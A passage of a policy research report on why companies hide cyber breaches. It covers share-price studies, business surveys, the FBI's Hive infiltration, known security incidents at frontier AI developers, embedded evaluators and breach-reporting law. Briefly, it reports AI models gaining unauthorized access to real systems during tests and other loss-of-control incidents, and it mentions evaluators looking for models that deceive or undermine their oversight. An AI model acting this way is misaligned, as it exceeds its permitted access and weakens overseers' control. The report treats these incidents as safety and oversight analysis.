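- In the other 86 cases, an outsider revealed the attack, and the company either called it immaterial or did not respond.

The researchers then ran an event study, comparing each company's share return with the market's around the day investors learned of the attack.

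| Average for each group | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Return over three trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Return over 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Damage the company reported, as a share of its market value | 0.62% | 1.81% |
| Severity score, out of 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Financial analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

For a company worth $10 billion, the gap between the two 30-day returns amounts to $284 million. This fits Dye's theory, which predicts that managers disclose minor bad news and withhold the worst. Amir and colleagues conclude that ordinary event studies understate the damage from cyberattacks because most of these studies rely on attacks that companies chose to announce.

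The share prices support this conclusion better than the other measures. The three-day difference would arise by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real difference between the groups. The figure is 9% for the severity score, which rates the type and amount of stolen data and the source of the breach. It is 11% for reported damage, partly because only 32 companies in the two groups published an estimate.

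Managers' own finances seem to affect whether companies disclose attacks. Excluding attacks that the companies called immaterial, 33% of the attacks were withheld at companies whose top executives held more stock and options than the median, compared with 23% at the others. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public. Managers were less likely to trade on an attack when state law clearly required them to report it. A manager who sells shares because of an attack presumably expects the news to lower the price, which makes it harder to believe that the company stayed silent because it thought the attack was unimportant.

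### How much suspicion it takes

The researchers also estimated how strongly investors must suspect an attack before managers will disclose one. In Dye's theory, a silent company's shares already carry a discount for the chance that it is hiding something. For the worst attack that managers are willing to announce, the loss equals that discount:

worst disclosed loss = suspicion × average hidden loss

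Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. They take the average hidden loss to be 3.56%, the 30-day fall after outsiders exposed an attack. Nobody can observe the largest loss that managers would disclose, but the average disclosed loss was 0.72%. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest, the largest is twice the average, or 1.44%, and dividing that by 3.56% gives 40%.

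The estimate is 45% using three-day returns and 69% using the damage figures that companies published. If losses are not spread evenly, the worst disclosed loss might be no larger than the average, which gives a minimum of 20%.

The study derived the 40% figure entirely from theory and price data, without asking investors what they suspected. It could not distinguish the average fall in share price after a disclosed attack from zero, so an estimate based on that average is unreliable. Also, if investors already thought an attack 40% likely, the share price should have fallen before the announcement, and the fall on the day of the announcement would understate the loss. The estimate is reasonable support for the idea that managers rarely volunteer bad news when nobody suspects it, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

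This suspicion is also different from p, the chance in the earlier inequality that a hidden breach will surface. Dye assumes that investors never discover what a manager withholds. Companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts watching them, as one would expect if managers hide more when p is low.

### Whether exposed attacks are unusual

Withheld attacks might look severe only because outsiders tend to find the severe ones. Suppose companies hide 80 small attacks and 20 large ones, and outsiders expose two of the small ones and ten of the large ones. A researcher would see 12 withheld attacks, ten of them large, and might wrongly conclude that companies mostly hide large attacks.

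The researchers tried to correct for this by using Verizon's totals to estimate how often attacks become known in each industry. In the information industry, the attacks in their sample came to about 38% of Verizon's total, roughly eight times the average across industries. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results. But the adjustment treats all attacks in an industry alike, so it cannot remove the bias if large attacks in that industry become known more often than small ones.

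Part of the fall in price may be a punishment for concealment. After accounting for the damage that companies reported, the researchers found that shares fell by about 2.3 percentage points more when a company had withheld the attack, although this result was not quite significant at the 5% level. If this effect is real, some of the 3.56% would belong to M in the earlier inequality, the penalty for concealment, rather than to L, the loss from publicity.

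The penalty disappeared in another test. The researchers compared companies incorporated in 25 states and Puerto Rico, which required companies to notify the attorney general of certain breaches, with companies incorporated elsewhere. The first group had withheld about 12% of attacks and the second 19%, and the researchers used this difference to isolate the effect of withholding. However, a company's place of incorporation is a poor guide to its notification duties. California's notification law also applies to companies incorporated elsewhere, and most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, which was not among the 25 states.

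A company may need longer than the two-day cutoff to understand an attack. When the researchers repeated the test with longer cutoffs, the results became stronger. If the company had known for more than two weeks before an outsider revealed the attack, its shares fell by 4.83% over 30 trading days, compared with 1.30% if it had known for less time. Companies that waited at least two weeks but then announced the attack themselves suffered no larger fall than those that announced promptly. Investors may forgive a late announcement more readily than an exposure, or the companies that eventually announced their attacks may have had milder ones.

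With only 47 withheld attacks, a few extreme cases could change the average substantially. Amir and Levi's version of *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*, which does not list Livne as an author, reports a fall of about 2.6% for withheld attacks. The effect has the same direction in both versions but differs in size.

No one seems to have repeated the comparison for attacks since December 2023, when the SEC's four-day rule took effect. Studies of filings under the rule cover only what companies disclosed. A proper replication would need new attacks that companies hid and outsiders exposed, and these can take years to become public. Yahoo's 2014 breach took almost two years. Researchers could compare company filings with the victim lists that ransomware gangs post online, but those lists leave out most companies that paid the ransom, and gangs sometimes invent victims.

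### What businesses tell official surveys

Official surveys can include breaches that never became public, because companies answer in confidence. The latest in the UK is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. The research firm Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of these, 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and 40% of that group had reported the most disruptive one to somebody outside the company.

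Few of the reports went to the police. If a business had told any outsider besides its own security or IT provider, the survey asked whom it had told.

| Recipient | Share of businesses that reported externally |
|---|---|
| Bank or credit card company | 26% |
| Internet or network provider | 11% |
| Action Fraud, the national center for reporting fraud and cybercrime | 9% |
| Suppliers or business partners | 8% |
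| Police | 6% |
| Customers | 5% |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator | 2% |
| National Crime Agency | 2% |

At most 40% of affected businesses are in this group, so the 6% of the group that went to the police make up no more than about 2.4% of all affected businesses. Even if no business told both the police and Action Fraud, the two together heard from at most about 6% of all affected businesses. Banks probably top the list because they can sometimes stop a payment, which the police can seldom do in time.

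Canadian businesses report incidents to the police more often, but still rarely. Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024) found that 13% of businesses affected by cyber incidents reported any to the police. The share was 10% in 2017, 12% in 2019 and 10% in 2021. The 2023 survey covered 12,462 businesses with at least ten employees and had a response rate of 71%, which is high for a business survey.

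The UK and Canadian figures are not directly comparable. The UK survey counts every attack a business noticed, including fraudulent emails that fooled nobody. The Canadian survey counts only incidents that affected the business, and it leaves out the smallest businesses. Both differences would tend to raise the Canadian share.

The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre estimates that victims report only 5% to 10% of fraud, according to The Canadian Press' *Fewer break-ins, more con jobs* (2026). The article also covers Statistics Canada results for 2025, published in October 2026, which show that scams and fraud hit 55% of affected businesses, up from 50% in 2023, while ransomware fell from 13% to 8%. It describes an eight-person electrical contractor in Ontario that paid C$36,070 to fraudsters posing as a supplier.

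Most incidents in these surveys have little in common with a theft of valuable research. In the UK, 51% of affected businesses experienced only phishing, in which criminals send messages to trick people into giving them money or access. The median business put the cost of its worst incident at £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. A company that deletes a fraudulent email without reporting it is not withholding information the police need.

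Larger businesses report slightly more often. In Canada in 2023, 16% of affected businesses with at least 250 employees went to the police, compared with 15% of medium-sized businesses and 12% of small ones. Large businesses have lawyers and security staff, and in the UK 76% of them have a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of businesses with fewer than ten employees. If not knowing what to do were the main obstacle to reporting, the gap between large and small businesses would probably be wider than four percentage points.

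### What the FBI saw inside Hive

In January 2023, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that only about 20% of the victims of Hive, a ransomware group, had reported a potential problem to law enforcement. Hive encrypted its victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. It had attacked more than 1,500 hospitals, school districts, companies and other organizations in over 80 countries. The FBI knew about victims who hadn't reported because its agents had secretly entered Hive's network in July 2022 and stayed inside for seven months.

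The FBI figure is better evidence than a survey in one respect, because the FBI could see who the victims were and so counted organizations that would never have answered a questionnaire. The incidents were also serious enough to leave a hospital unable to open its files, yet around four in five victims did not report them.

The figure covers one gang over seven months, and it includes schools and hospitals as well as companies. Some foreign victims may have told their own police without the FBI learning of it, so the true share of victims who reported may be higher. Ransomware victims also have a particular reason to stay silent, because many are negotiating with criminals who tell them not to call the police.

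Hive's victims may have underestimated the value of reporting. Anyone who called the FBI during those months could have received a free decryption key, but the FBI could not advertise the keys without revealing that it had infiltrated Hive's network. A company that expected no practical help from the FBI would have set B, the value of government help, far too low. That mistake could explain why a company stayed silent even if it did not fear investors or lawsuits.

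### Private and listed companies

None of these sources directly compares private with listed companies. The share-price study includes only listed ones. The database behind it holds thousands of other incidents, but the contributors removed most of the victims' names, and the researchers think many of these victims were private companies. The British and Canadian figures group businesses by size, and even a company with 250 employees is usually private.

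The study of listed companies gives some reason to expect that private companies are more likely to withhold attacks. On average, the listed companies that withheld attacks were smaller and had fewer stock analysts following them than those that disclosed attacks. They had also reported an average of 0.66 serious weaknesses in their financial controls over the previous five years, compared with 0.08 for the companies that disclosed. Private companies usually have no stock analysts following them and do not have to publish such weaknesses.

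But a private company also has less to fear from the stock market's reaction to a breach, and its executives cannot easily sell their shares before the news comes out. These differences would give it less reason to hide a breach. Only a survey that included ownership, or a list of victims like the FBI's, could show which effect is larger.

### Fear of harm or simpler reasons

When businesses explain why they did not call the police, they mostly say they did not need to. Statistics Canada asked those that had not reported every incident in 2023. The most common answers were:

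1. They had resolved the incident internally (55%).
2. The incident was too minor (35%).
3. IT consultants or contractors had resolved it (31%).

Businesses could give more than one answer. "Resolved internally" was also the most common answer for 2019, at 49%. The ranking suggests that businesses usually stay silent for mundane reasons, and less often because they fear publicity, lawsuits or investors.

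However, "resolved internally" describes what a business did and may not explain why. A company afraid of publicity would also resolve a breach internally, so it could truthfully choose that answer. Executives may also be reluctant to say in a government survey that they were protecting their reputation.

Wanamaker's *Profile of Canadian Businesses who Report Cybercrime to Police*, a study of the 2017 Canadian data for Public Safety Canada, found that businesses that did not report incidents mostly said they had resolved them themselves or through a consultant. Larger businesses gave different reasons from small and medium-sized ones, so an average dominated by small businesses may be a poor guide to why a large technology company would not report. Earlier research that Public Safety Canada reviews suggests that companies also decide against reporting because they think an incident is not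 severe enough, fear bad publicity and the disruption of an investigation, and have no guarantee of compensation.

Averages can also hide why rare, severe breaches go unreported. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have an incident, 950 of them minor and 50 severe. Businesses don't tell the police about 900 of the minor incidents because they seem too trivial, or about 40 of the severe ones because executives fear the consequences. In a survey, fear would account for only 40 of the 940 unreported incidents, or about 4%, even though it kept 80% of the severe breaches from being reported.

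Other survey findings fit the simpler reasons. Only 32% of UK businesses have guidance on when to report an incident to outsiders. When DSIT asked all the businesses what they do or would do after an incident, 49% chose informing a regulator "when required". Some of the rest may not have a regulator, but others may not know their duties.

The harm that companies fear was also uncommon. Among UK businesses that had identified a breach or attack, 5% said it had cost them revenue or share value, 3% said it had damaged their reputation, and 1% had paid fines or related legal costs. These figures can't prove the fear is groundless. Most of the incidents were trivial, and most never became public, so some companies may have reported no damage to their reputation because they had kept the incident quiet.

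Several findings suggest that reporting to the police becomes more likely as losses grow, at least among ordinary businesses. According to Statistics Canada, Canadian businesses that went to the police in 2019 had spent an average of C$27,000 recovering from incidents, compared with C$11,000 for all affected businesses. They were also twice as likely to have insurance policies (34% against 17%). In a 2021 analysis of earlier UK surveys, the criminologist Steven Kemp and three colleagues found that businesses reported cybercrime more often when it had harmed them and when they treated cybersecurity as a high priority, but found no link with insurance.

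This seems to contradict the study of share prices, in which companies kept the worst attacks from investors. The audience may explain the difference, because a company can tell the police confidentially but can tell its shareholders only in public. The losses also differ in scale. A business that has lost C$27,000 has little reputation at stake and may want its money back, so reporting is worth the trouble. A listed company that stands to lose 3.56% of its value may lose far more from publicity than the police could recover. Reporting could therefore rise with severity up to a point and then fall.

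Fear of lawsuits is harder to confirm. Listed companies most often say they did not disclose an attack because it was immaterial, but Amir and colleagues think the true reason is "probably litigation", because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. They did not measure this. But in their sample, 22% of the companies that disclosed attacks were in high-tech industries, where shareholders sue more often, compared with 9% of those that withheld them. The researchers suggest that companies in these industries disclose because they fear being sued for concealment. High-tech companies may also just be better at detecting attacks.

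In a 2023 survey by Bitdefender, which sells security software, 42% of IT and security staff said someone had told them to keep a breach confidential when they knew they should report it, and about 30% said they had kept such a breach confidential. These answers are direct evidence that some employers order silence. But the survey covered only about 400 people, all at organizations with more than 1,000 employees, and the respondents judged which breaches they should have reported. Bitdefender also benefits when breaches seem common and badly handled.

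The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025 technical report* lists weaknesses common in other cybersecurity surveys. Many cover only larger organizations with specialist staff, include few UK companies, or recruit respondents entirely online. The focus on large organizations matters less for frontier AI developers, which are large themselves, but sampling whoever answers an online questionnaire is a poor way to estimate how many companies hide breaches.

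The data suggest that businesses mostly don't report everyday incidents because little happened or because they fixed the problem themselves. For severe breaches, the Hive figure rules out triviality as the usual reason, but it doesn't show whether victims feared that reporting would harm them or believed the police would not help. The best evidence of fear is indirect and comes from 47 attacks, all at least a decade old, on listed companies.

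## What AI developers have reported, and how far the research applies to them

The study of withheld attacks ends in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, so it predates every frontier AI model. Outsiders' knowledge of security incidents at AI developers comes from the few that became public. The table covers the main breaches, along with accidental exposures and breaches at suppliers. It leaves out loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

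| Date and company | What outsiders could see or copy | Who made it public | How long that took | Did the company tell a government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, Google | Confidential files on AI chips and supercomputers | US prosecutors | About three months after Google found the theft | Yes |
| Early 2023, OpenAI | Research discussions on a staff forum | The New York Times | About 15 months after OpenAI told its staff | No |
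| March 2023, OpenAI | Chat titles and some payment details | Users, then OpenAI | Four days for OpenAI's explanation | Italy's regulator said no |
| January 2025, DeepSeek | A database of chats and access keys | Wiz, a security firm | Not known | Not known |
| July 2025, xAI | At least 52 internal models | The journalist Brian Krebs | Days | Not known |
| November 2025, Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier | Account details of some OpenAI users | OpenAI | 18 days after Mixpanel noticed | Not known |
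| March 2026, Anthropic | Details of the unreleased Mythos model, then source code | Fortune, for the Mythos details | Not known | Not known |
| March 2026, Mercor, a supplier to several developers | Contractors' personal data and possibly training methods | Mercor and the hackers | Public within the month | Not known |
| April 2026, Anthropic | Use of Mythos Preview | Bloomberg | About two weeks | Not known |
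| April 2026, Anthropic (possibly the same incident) | Use of several models, including Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About four months | Not known |

OpenAI's early 2023 breach is the only one with an explanation of why the company did not tell law enforcement. Its executives thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to another state, so they concluded that national security was not at risk.

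In Google's case, an engineer named Linwei Ding copied the files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. Google said it quickly referred the case to law enforcement. FBI agents searched Ding's home in January 2024, and prosecutors announced charges that March. The report led to publicity, as companies fear, but also to Ding's conviction by a jury in January 2026.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions security gaps at DeepSeek and xAI. Outsiders found both. A staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency caused the xAI leak by accidentally publishing a key to the company's models. It is unclear whether xAI reported the leak to any agency that could investigate who had used the key.

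### Breaches at suppliers

Mixpanel tracked how developers used OpenAI's website for its API, the interface that connects their software to its models. Hackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message. Mixpanel detected them on November 8, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), though OpenAI (2025) gives November 9. OpenAI received the affected data on November 25, Techlomedia (2025) reports, and disclosed the breach the next day.

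The hackers took no passwords, payment details or chats, so California's notification law would probably not have required OpenAI to tell these users. OpenAI could also truthfully say that nobody had breached its own systems, which made the news less embarrassing. OpenAI's published terms require suppliers to report incidents within 48 hours, but it is not clear when Mixpanel first warned OpenAI.

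The Mercor breach put more valuable information at risk. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hackers reached Mercor through malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting software to AI models. According to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), the attack on LiteLLM affected thousands of firms, and the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the breach.

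The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. If Mercor's files described how a customer trains its models, that customer may have lost a trade secret without anyone entering its network. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether that happened.

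### Unauthorized access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Members of a private online forum started using it the same day. Bloomberg first reported this on April 21, relying on a person familiar with the matter, screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That person said the group had used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity.

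One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. So a breach at a supplier helped cause another at its customer within weeks. Anthropic was already investigating the Mercor theft when it announced Mythos Preview, but it may not have realized which of the stolen details would matter.

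Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of activity beyond a supplier's systems. Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, repeats one security expert's view that if a random forum could get in, China already had. That is speculation, but an intelligence agency could have checked whether anyone else had used the same route. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, reports that officials knew of the access by the time Bloomberg's story appeared, and that the Reserve Bank of Australia said it was assessing the implications with other agencies. It is not known whether Anthropic had told any government before then.

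Anthropic's risk report of August 14 described a very similar incident, which involved the unintended route to its models mentioned earlier. An outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The Next Web reports that the contractors used models outside their assigned work. The month, the model and the two weeks of access match Bloomberg's story, and the tip could have been a reporter's request for comment.

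Other details fit less well. The contractors had exploited a flaw, while the forum group had guessed a location. Bloomberg's source said the group still had access when the story ran, but Anthropic says it contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning of it. If these were two incidents, the public heard nothing about the second for about four months.

The same risk report disclosed a longer failure, in which Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The contractors had permission to use the models, so this was not a breach, but Anthropic concluded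 from it that similar problems it did not know about were more likely to exist.

### Why these cases give no reporting rate

A reporting rate is the number of breaches that companies reported divided by the number they knew about. In the table, one company told a government, two apparently did not, and it is unknown whether the other seven did. The rate for these ten incidents could therefore be from 10% to 80%. If developers had also hidden ten more breaches from everyone, the range would be 5% to 40%.

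How incidents become public also distorts the list. Journalists are more likely to hear about a breach if employees are unhappy with how the company handled it. A confidential report to the FBI usually becomes public only if prosecutors charge somebody, so a developer that reported an intruder who was never caught might not appear in the table.

Developers also miss incidents. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and began the review only after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. These were loss-of-control incidents, and a human intruder who deletes logs could be even harder to notice.

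Anthropic's current security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use previously unknown flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic thinks no frontier developer can yet withstand such attackers. A theft by a foreign government is therefore among the breaches most likely to go undetected, though it is probably the one US officials would most want to hear about.

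### How AI developers differ from other firms

The small businesses and minor incidents in the official surveys are a poor guide to AI developers. Hive's victims are not a much better one, because they had lost the use of their own files and urgently needed help. If an intruder copies a developer's weights, the developer still has them and can carry on as before.

The listed companies in the share-price study are a better match. They announced 52% of the attacks against them before outsiders discovered the attacks, or at the same time. AI developers were the first to announce only two of the ten incidents in the table. This may mean that AI developers are less forthcoming, but the table is short, includes accidents, and is weighted toward incidents that interest journalists.

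Several features of the AI business give reason to expect less reporting. The clearest is that a thief can take a developer's most valuable property without harming any consumer. OpenAI said it kept its 2023 breach from the public partly because no customer data was stolen. When the Mixpanel breach exposed users' data, OpenAI told them within a day of receiving the details. The two incidents differed in other ways too, since Mixpanel would probably have had to tell its other customers anyway. Still, the contrast is consistent with laws and contracts that require notice for breaches of personal data but not for theft of research.

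Frontier developers also hold an unusually large share of their value in secrets. According to AI Frontiers, the most capable models spend months inside a company before release, and some may never be released. In the earlier inequality, a larger loss from publicity makes silence more attractive. Google and OpenAI fit this pattern in 2023, since the files stolen from Google were a small part of Alphabet's value, while OpenAI had no other large business. But Google also knew who the thief was, which made a criminal case much more promising.

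The evidence about fundraising is weaker. OpenAI's 2023 breach happened around the time of a share sale to venture capital firms, but nobody has shown that the sale influenced its decision about disclosing the breach. Anthropic published its account of the contractors' access about ten weeks before it filed publicly for its stock offering. A company about to list has a reason to reveal old incidents, because buyers who know about them cannot later say that it hid them. Companies might therefore delay bad news during a private funding round but release it before a public offering.

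Lawsuits quickly followed the breach at Mercor. By late April 2026, the company faced at least seven class actions over the exposure of contractors' information, including biometric data, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs were people whose data had leaked, and they would have had much less to sue over if the hackers had taken only training methods. Fear of consumer lawsuits therefore better explains why a company would hide a leak of personal data than why it would hide a theft of weights.

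Other features of the industry should encourage reporting. Developers work closely with governments. Anthropic, for example, lists testing partnerships with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. It also knows which authorities to contact, since it says in its threat report for September 2026 that it shared intelligence with them "where appropriate" about customers who had misused its models for cyberattacks (Anthropic, 2026). But reporting a customer's crime is easier than reporting your own weak security, and the public record has many more examples of the first.

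A company may also hesitate to give officials new evidence of a security problem if it is already in a dispute over whether the government can trust it. US officials had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" by the time of the Mythos access, even though the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model.

Insiders made at least one breach public when they told The New York Times about the 2023 hack of OpenAI. But the news came out over a year later, too late to help the FBI catch the hacker. Anthropic gives its staff an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety commitments. Staff could use it to alert senior managers to a hidden breach, but those managers may be the people who decided to hide it.

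Candour seems to improve a developer's reputation, at least among people who follow AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thanked the company for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, and his opinion of it improved moderately. He added the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. The company had removed one incident completely from the public version. A review written by its own Claude model, at the company's request, rated this incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account.

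The known disclosures fit Dye's theory that companies announce minor bad news and withhold the worst. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the contractors' access after establishing that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data. No leading developer has publicly announced that an outsider copied the weights of its best unreleased model. This may never have happened, or developers may not have noticed or admitted it.

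### What developers promise to tell governments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for such promises in late 2025. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second security level, ASL-2. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information with authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The Institute found no comparable promise from the other three.

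Both promises concern what a model can do. Stealing a model does not make it more capable, so a developer could keep both promises and still say nothing about a theft. Anthropic has since revised its policy, and the promise to notify the government may have changed in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

Anthropic published its separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 and other rules. The framework covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic's public summary of its commitments, updated in July 2026, describes partnerships, audits and staff reporting channels but includes no general promise to tell a government about a breach.

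Developers have agreed to tell one another more than they have publicly promised to tell governments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about threats, including unauthorized access to frontier models. The Institute could not establish how the companies use the agreement. Gordon and colleagues' model suggests that firms will share little if sharing is voluntary, and the companies that would benefit from a warning compete directly with the company giving it.

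The European code of practice is more specific. Signatories must send an initial report, updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must cover the root cause, which a company's lawyers might prefer not to put in writing. Signatories must also keep the documents for at least five years.

### What evaluators inside the companies might notice

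In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators' job would be partly to check safety practices and "report incidents". The proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), does not specify who would receive those reports.

Anthropic began the following month with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, giving six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot make everything public because some information could help attackers or is commercially sensitive.

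These terms give Anthropic less control than it had over an earlier METR review of one section of the August risk report, when it could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions. But the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they were unlikely to find an incident that version left out. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto but can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

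Evaluators could make a hidden breach more likely to surface because more people would know about it. In the first invented example, a hidden breach had a 20% chance of surfacing, and reporting became the cheaper choice above 30%. If six evaluators learn of the breach and each has an independent 3% chance of exposing it, the chance that it surfaces rises to 1 − (0.80 × 0.97⁶), or about 33%, which is enough to change the company's decision.

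That calculation holds only if the evaluators find out about the intrusion. METR's task is to assess the risks of Anthropic's models, and a team that reads training records may have no reason to look at login records. A company that wanted to hide an intrusion could tell only its security staff and lawyers, as many breached companies already do. Anthropic could also argue that details of a theft would help other attackers, which is one of its stated reasons for keeping information private.

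Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. He argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has acknowledged the social ties. Independence would matter most if an evaluator came across a breach outside its assignment and had to decide whether to press the company about it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. In September, Altman had promised access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz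 (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but also concluded that the agreements fell short of the promise.

The assignments have little to do with intruders, as two of them show. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing the company's tests for behavior such as deception. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to undermine their own training or oversight. Both teams are more likely to notice another loss of control than a theft of model weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the events behind the Hugging Face attack, because those events began much earlier in development.

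Apollo did secure one right that could make it harder to conceal a breach. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI closed off part of its systems after a breach, Apollo might be able to tell the public that it had lost access, even without knowing why.

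## Protections for companies that report and penalties for those that hide

AI developers have made few promises to governments about breaches, so lawmakers have tried to change what a company gains and loses by reporting one. In the earlier inequality, a confidentiality rule lowers q, the chance that a reported breach becomes public. A shield against lawsuits lowers L, the loss from publicity, for companies that report, and a penalty for concealment raises M.

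In the first invented example, reporting cost $240 million and staying silent cost $160 million. Reporting would become cheaper than silence if confidentiality cut q from 50% to below 34%, or if a shield from lawsuits removed more than $160 million of the $500 million loss. US law offers both confidentiality and shields, but the shields mostly cover lawsuits about the report itself, and people usually sue over the breach instead.

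### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2015 Act lets companies share two kinds of information about threats with the federal government and with one another. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of an intruder's server, a sample of malicious software, the flaw the intruder used or a description of what the intruder copied. A defensive measure is a way of detecting or blocking a threat, such as a firewall rule. Before sharing either, a company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.

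An AI developer could therefore tell the government that an intruder used a stolen administrator key and copied the weights of an unreleased model. It probably could not claim protection for board minutes or a history of security warnings its managers had ignored.

The definitions also fit distillation attacks poorly. In these attacks, someone copies a model by training a rival on its answers, and may use ordinary paid accounts without ever breaking in. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks the Act could already cover much of what AI companies need to share but wants Congress to add definitions for distillation.

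The Act addresses several of the risks that lawyers worry about:

- **Lawsuits.** Courts must promptly dismiss a claim against a private company for sharing an indicator in accordance with the Act, under the section codified as the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024).
- **Privilege.** Sharing an indicator with the federal government does not waive privilege or trade-secret protection.
- **Public records.** Federal and state agencies may not release shared indicators under public-records laws.
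- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law.
- **Regulators.** No federal, state or local agency may use a shared indicator to regulate a company's "lawful activities", although agencies may draw on it when they write new security rules.

Because of the word "lawful," a regulator could argue that the ban does not apply if an indicator reveals that a company broke a security law.

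The shield against lawsuits also depends on whom the company contacts. It generally covers reports sent through official channels at CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, and follow-up conversations about those reports. A company that emails the FBI first keeps the protections for privilege and public records but does not get the shield. This matters little to a company that mainly fears a customer's lawsuit over the breach, because the shield would not stop that lawsuit.

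The Act is in force as of early December 2026, but only until December 11. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. On November 12, 2025, Congress revived it through January 30, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, 2025). It then lapsed again for a few days. On February 3, President Trump signed a renewal that applied retroactively to the first lapse (law firm Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill in September set the current expiration date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

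Congress may not renew the Act in time. According to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, the House version of the annual defense bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if Congress also restricts the government's contacts with social media companies, a condition that has little to do with breach reports.

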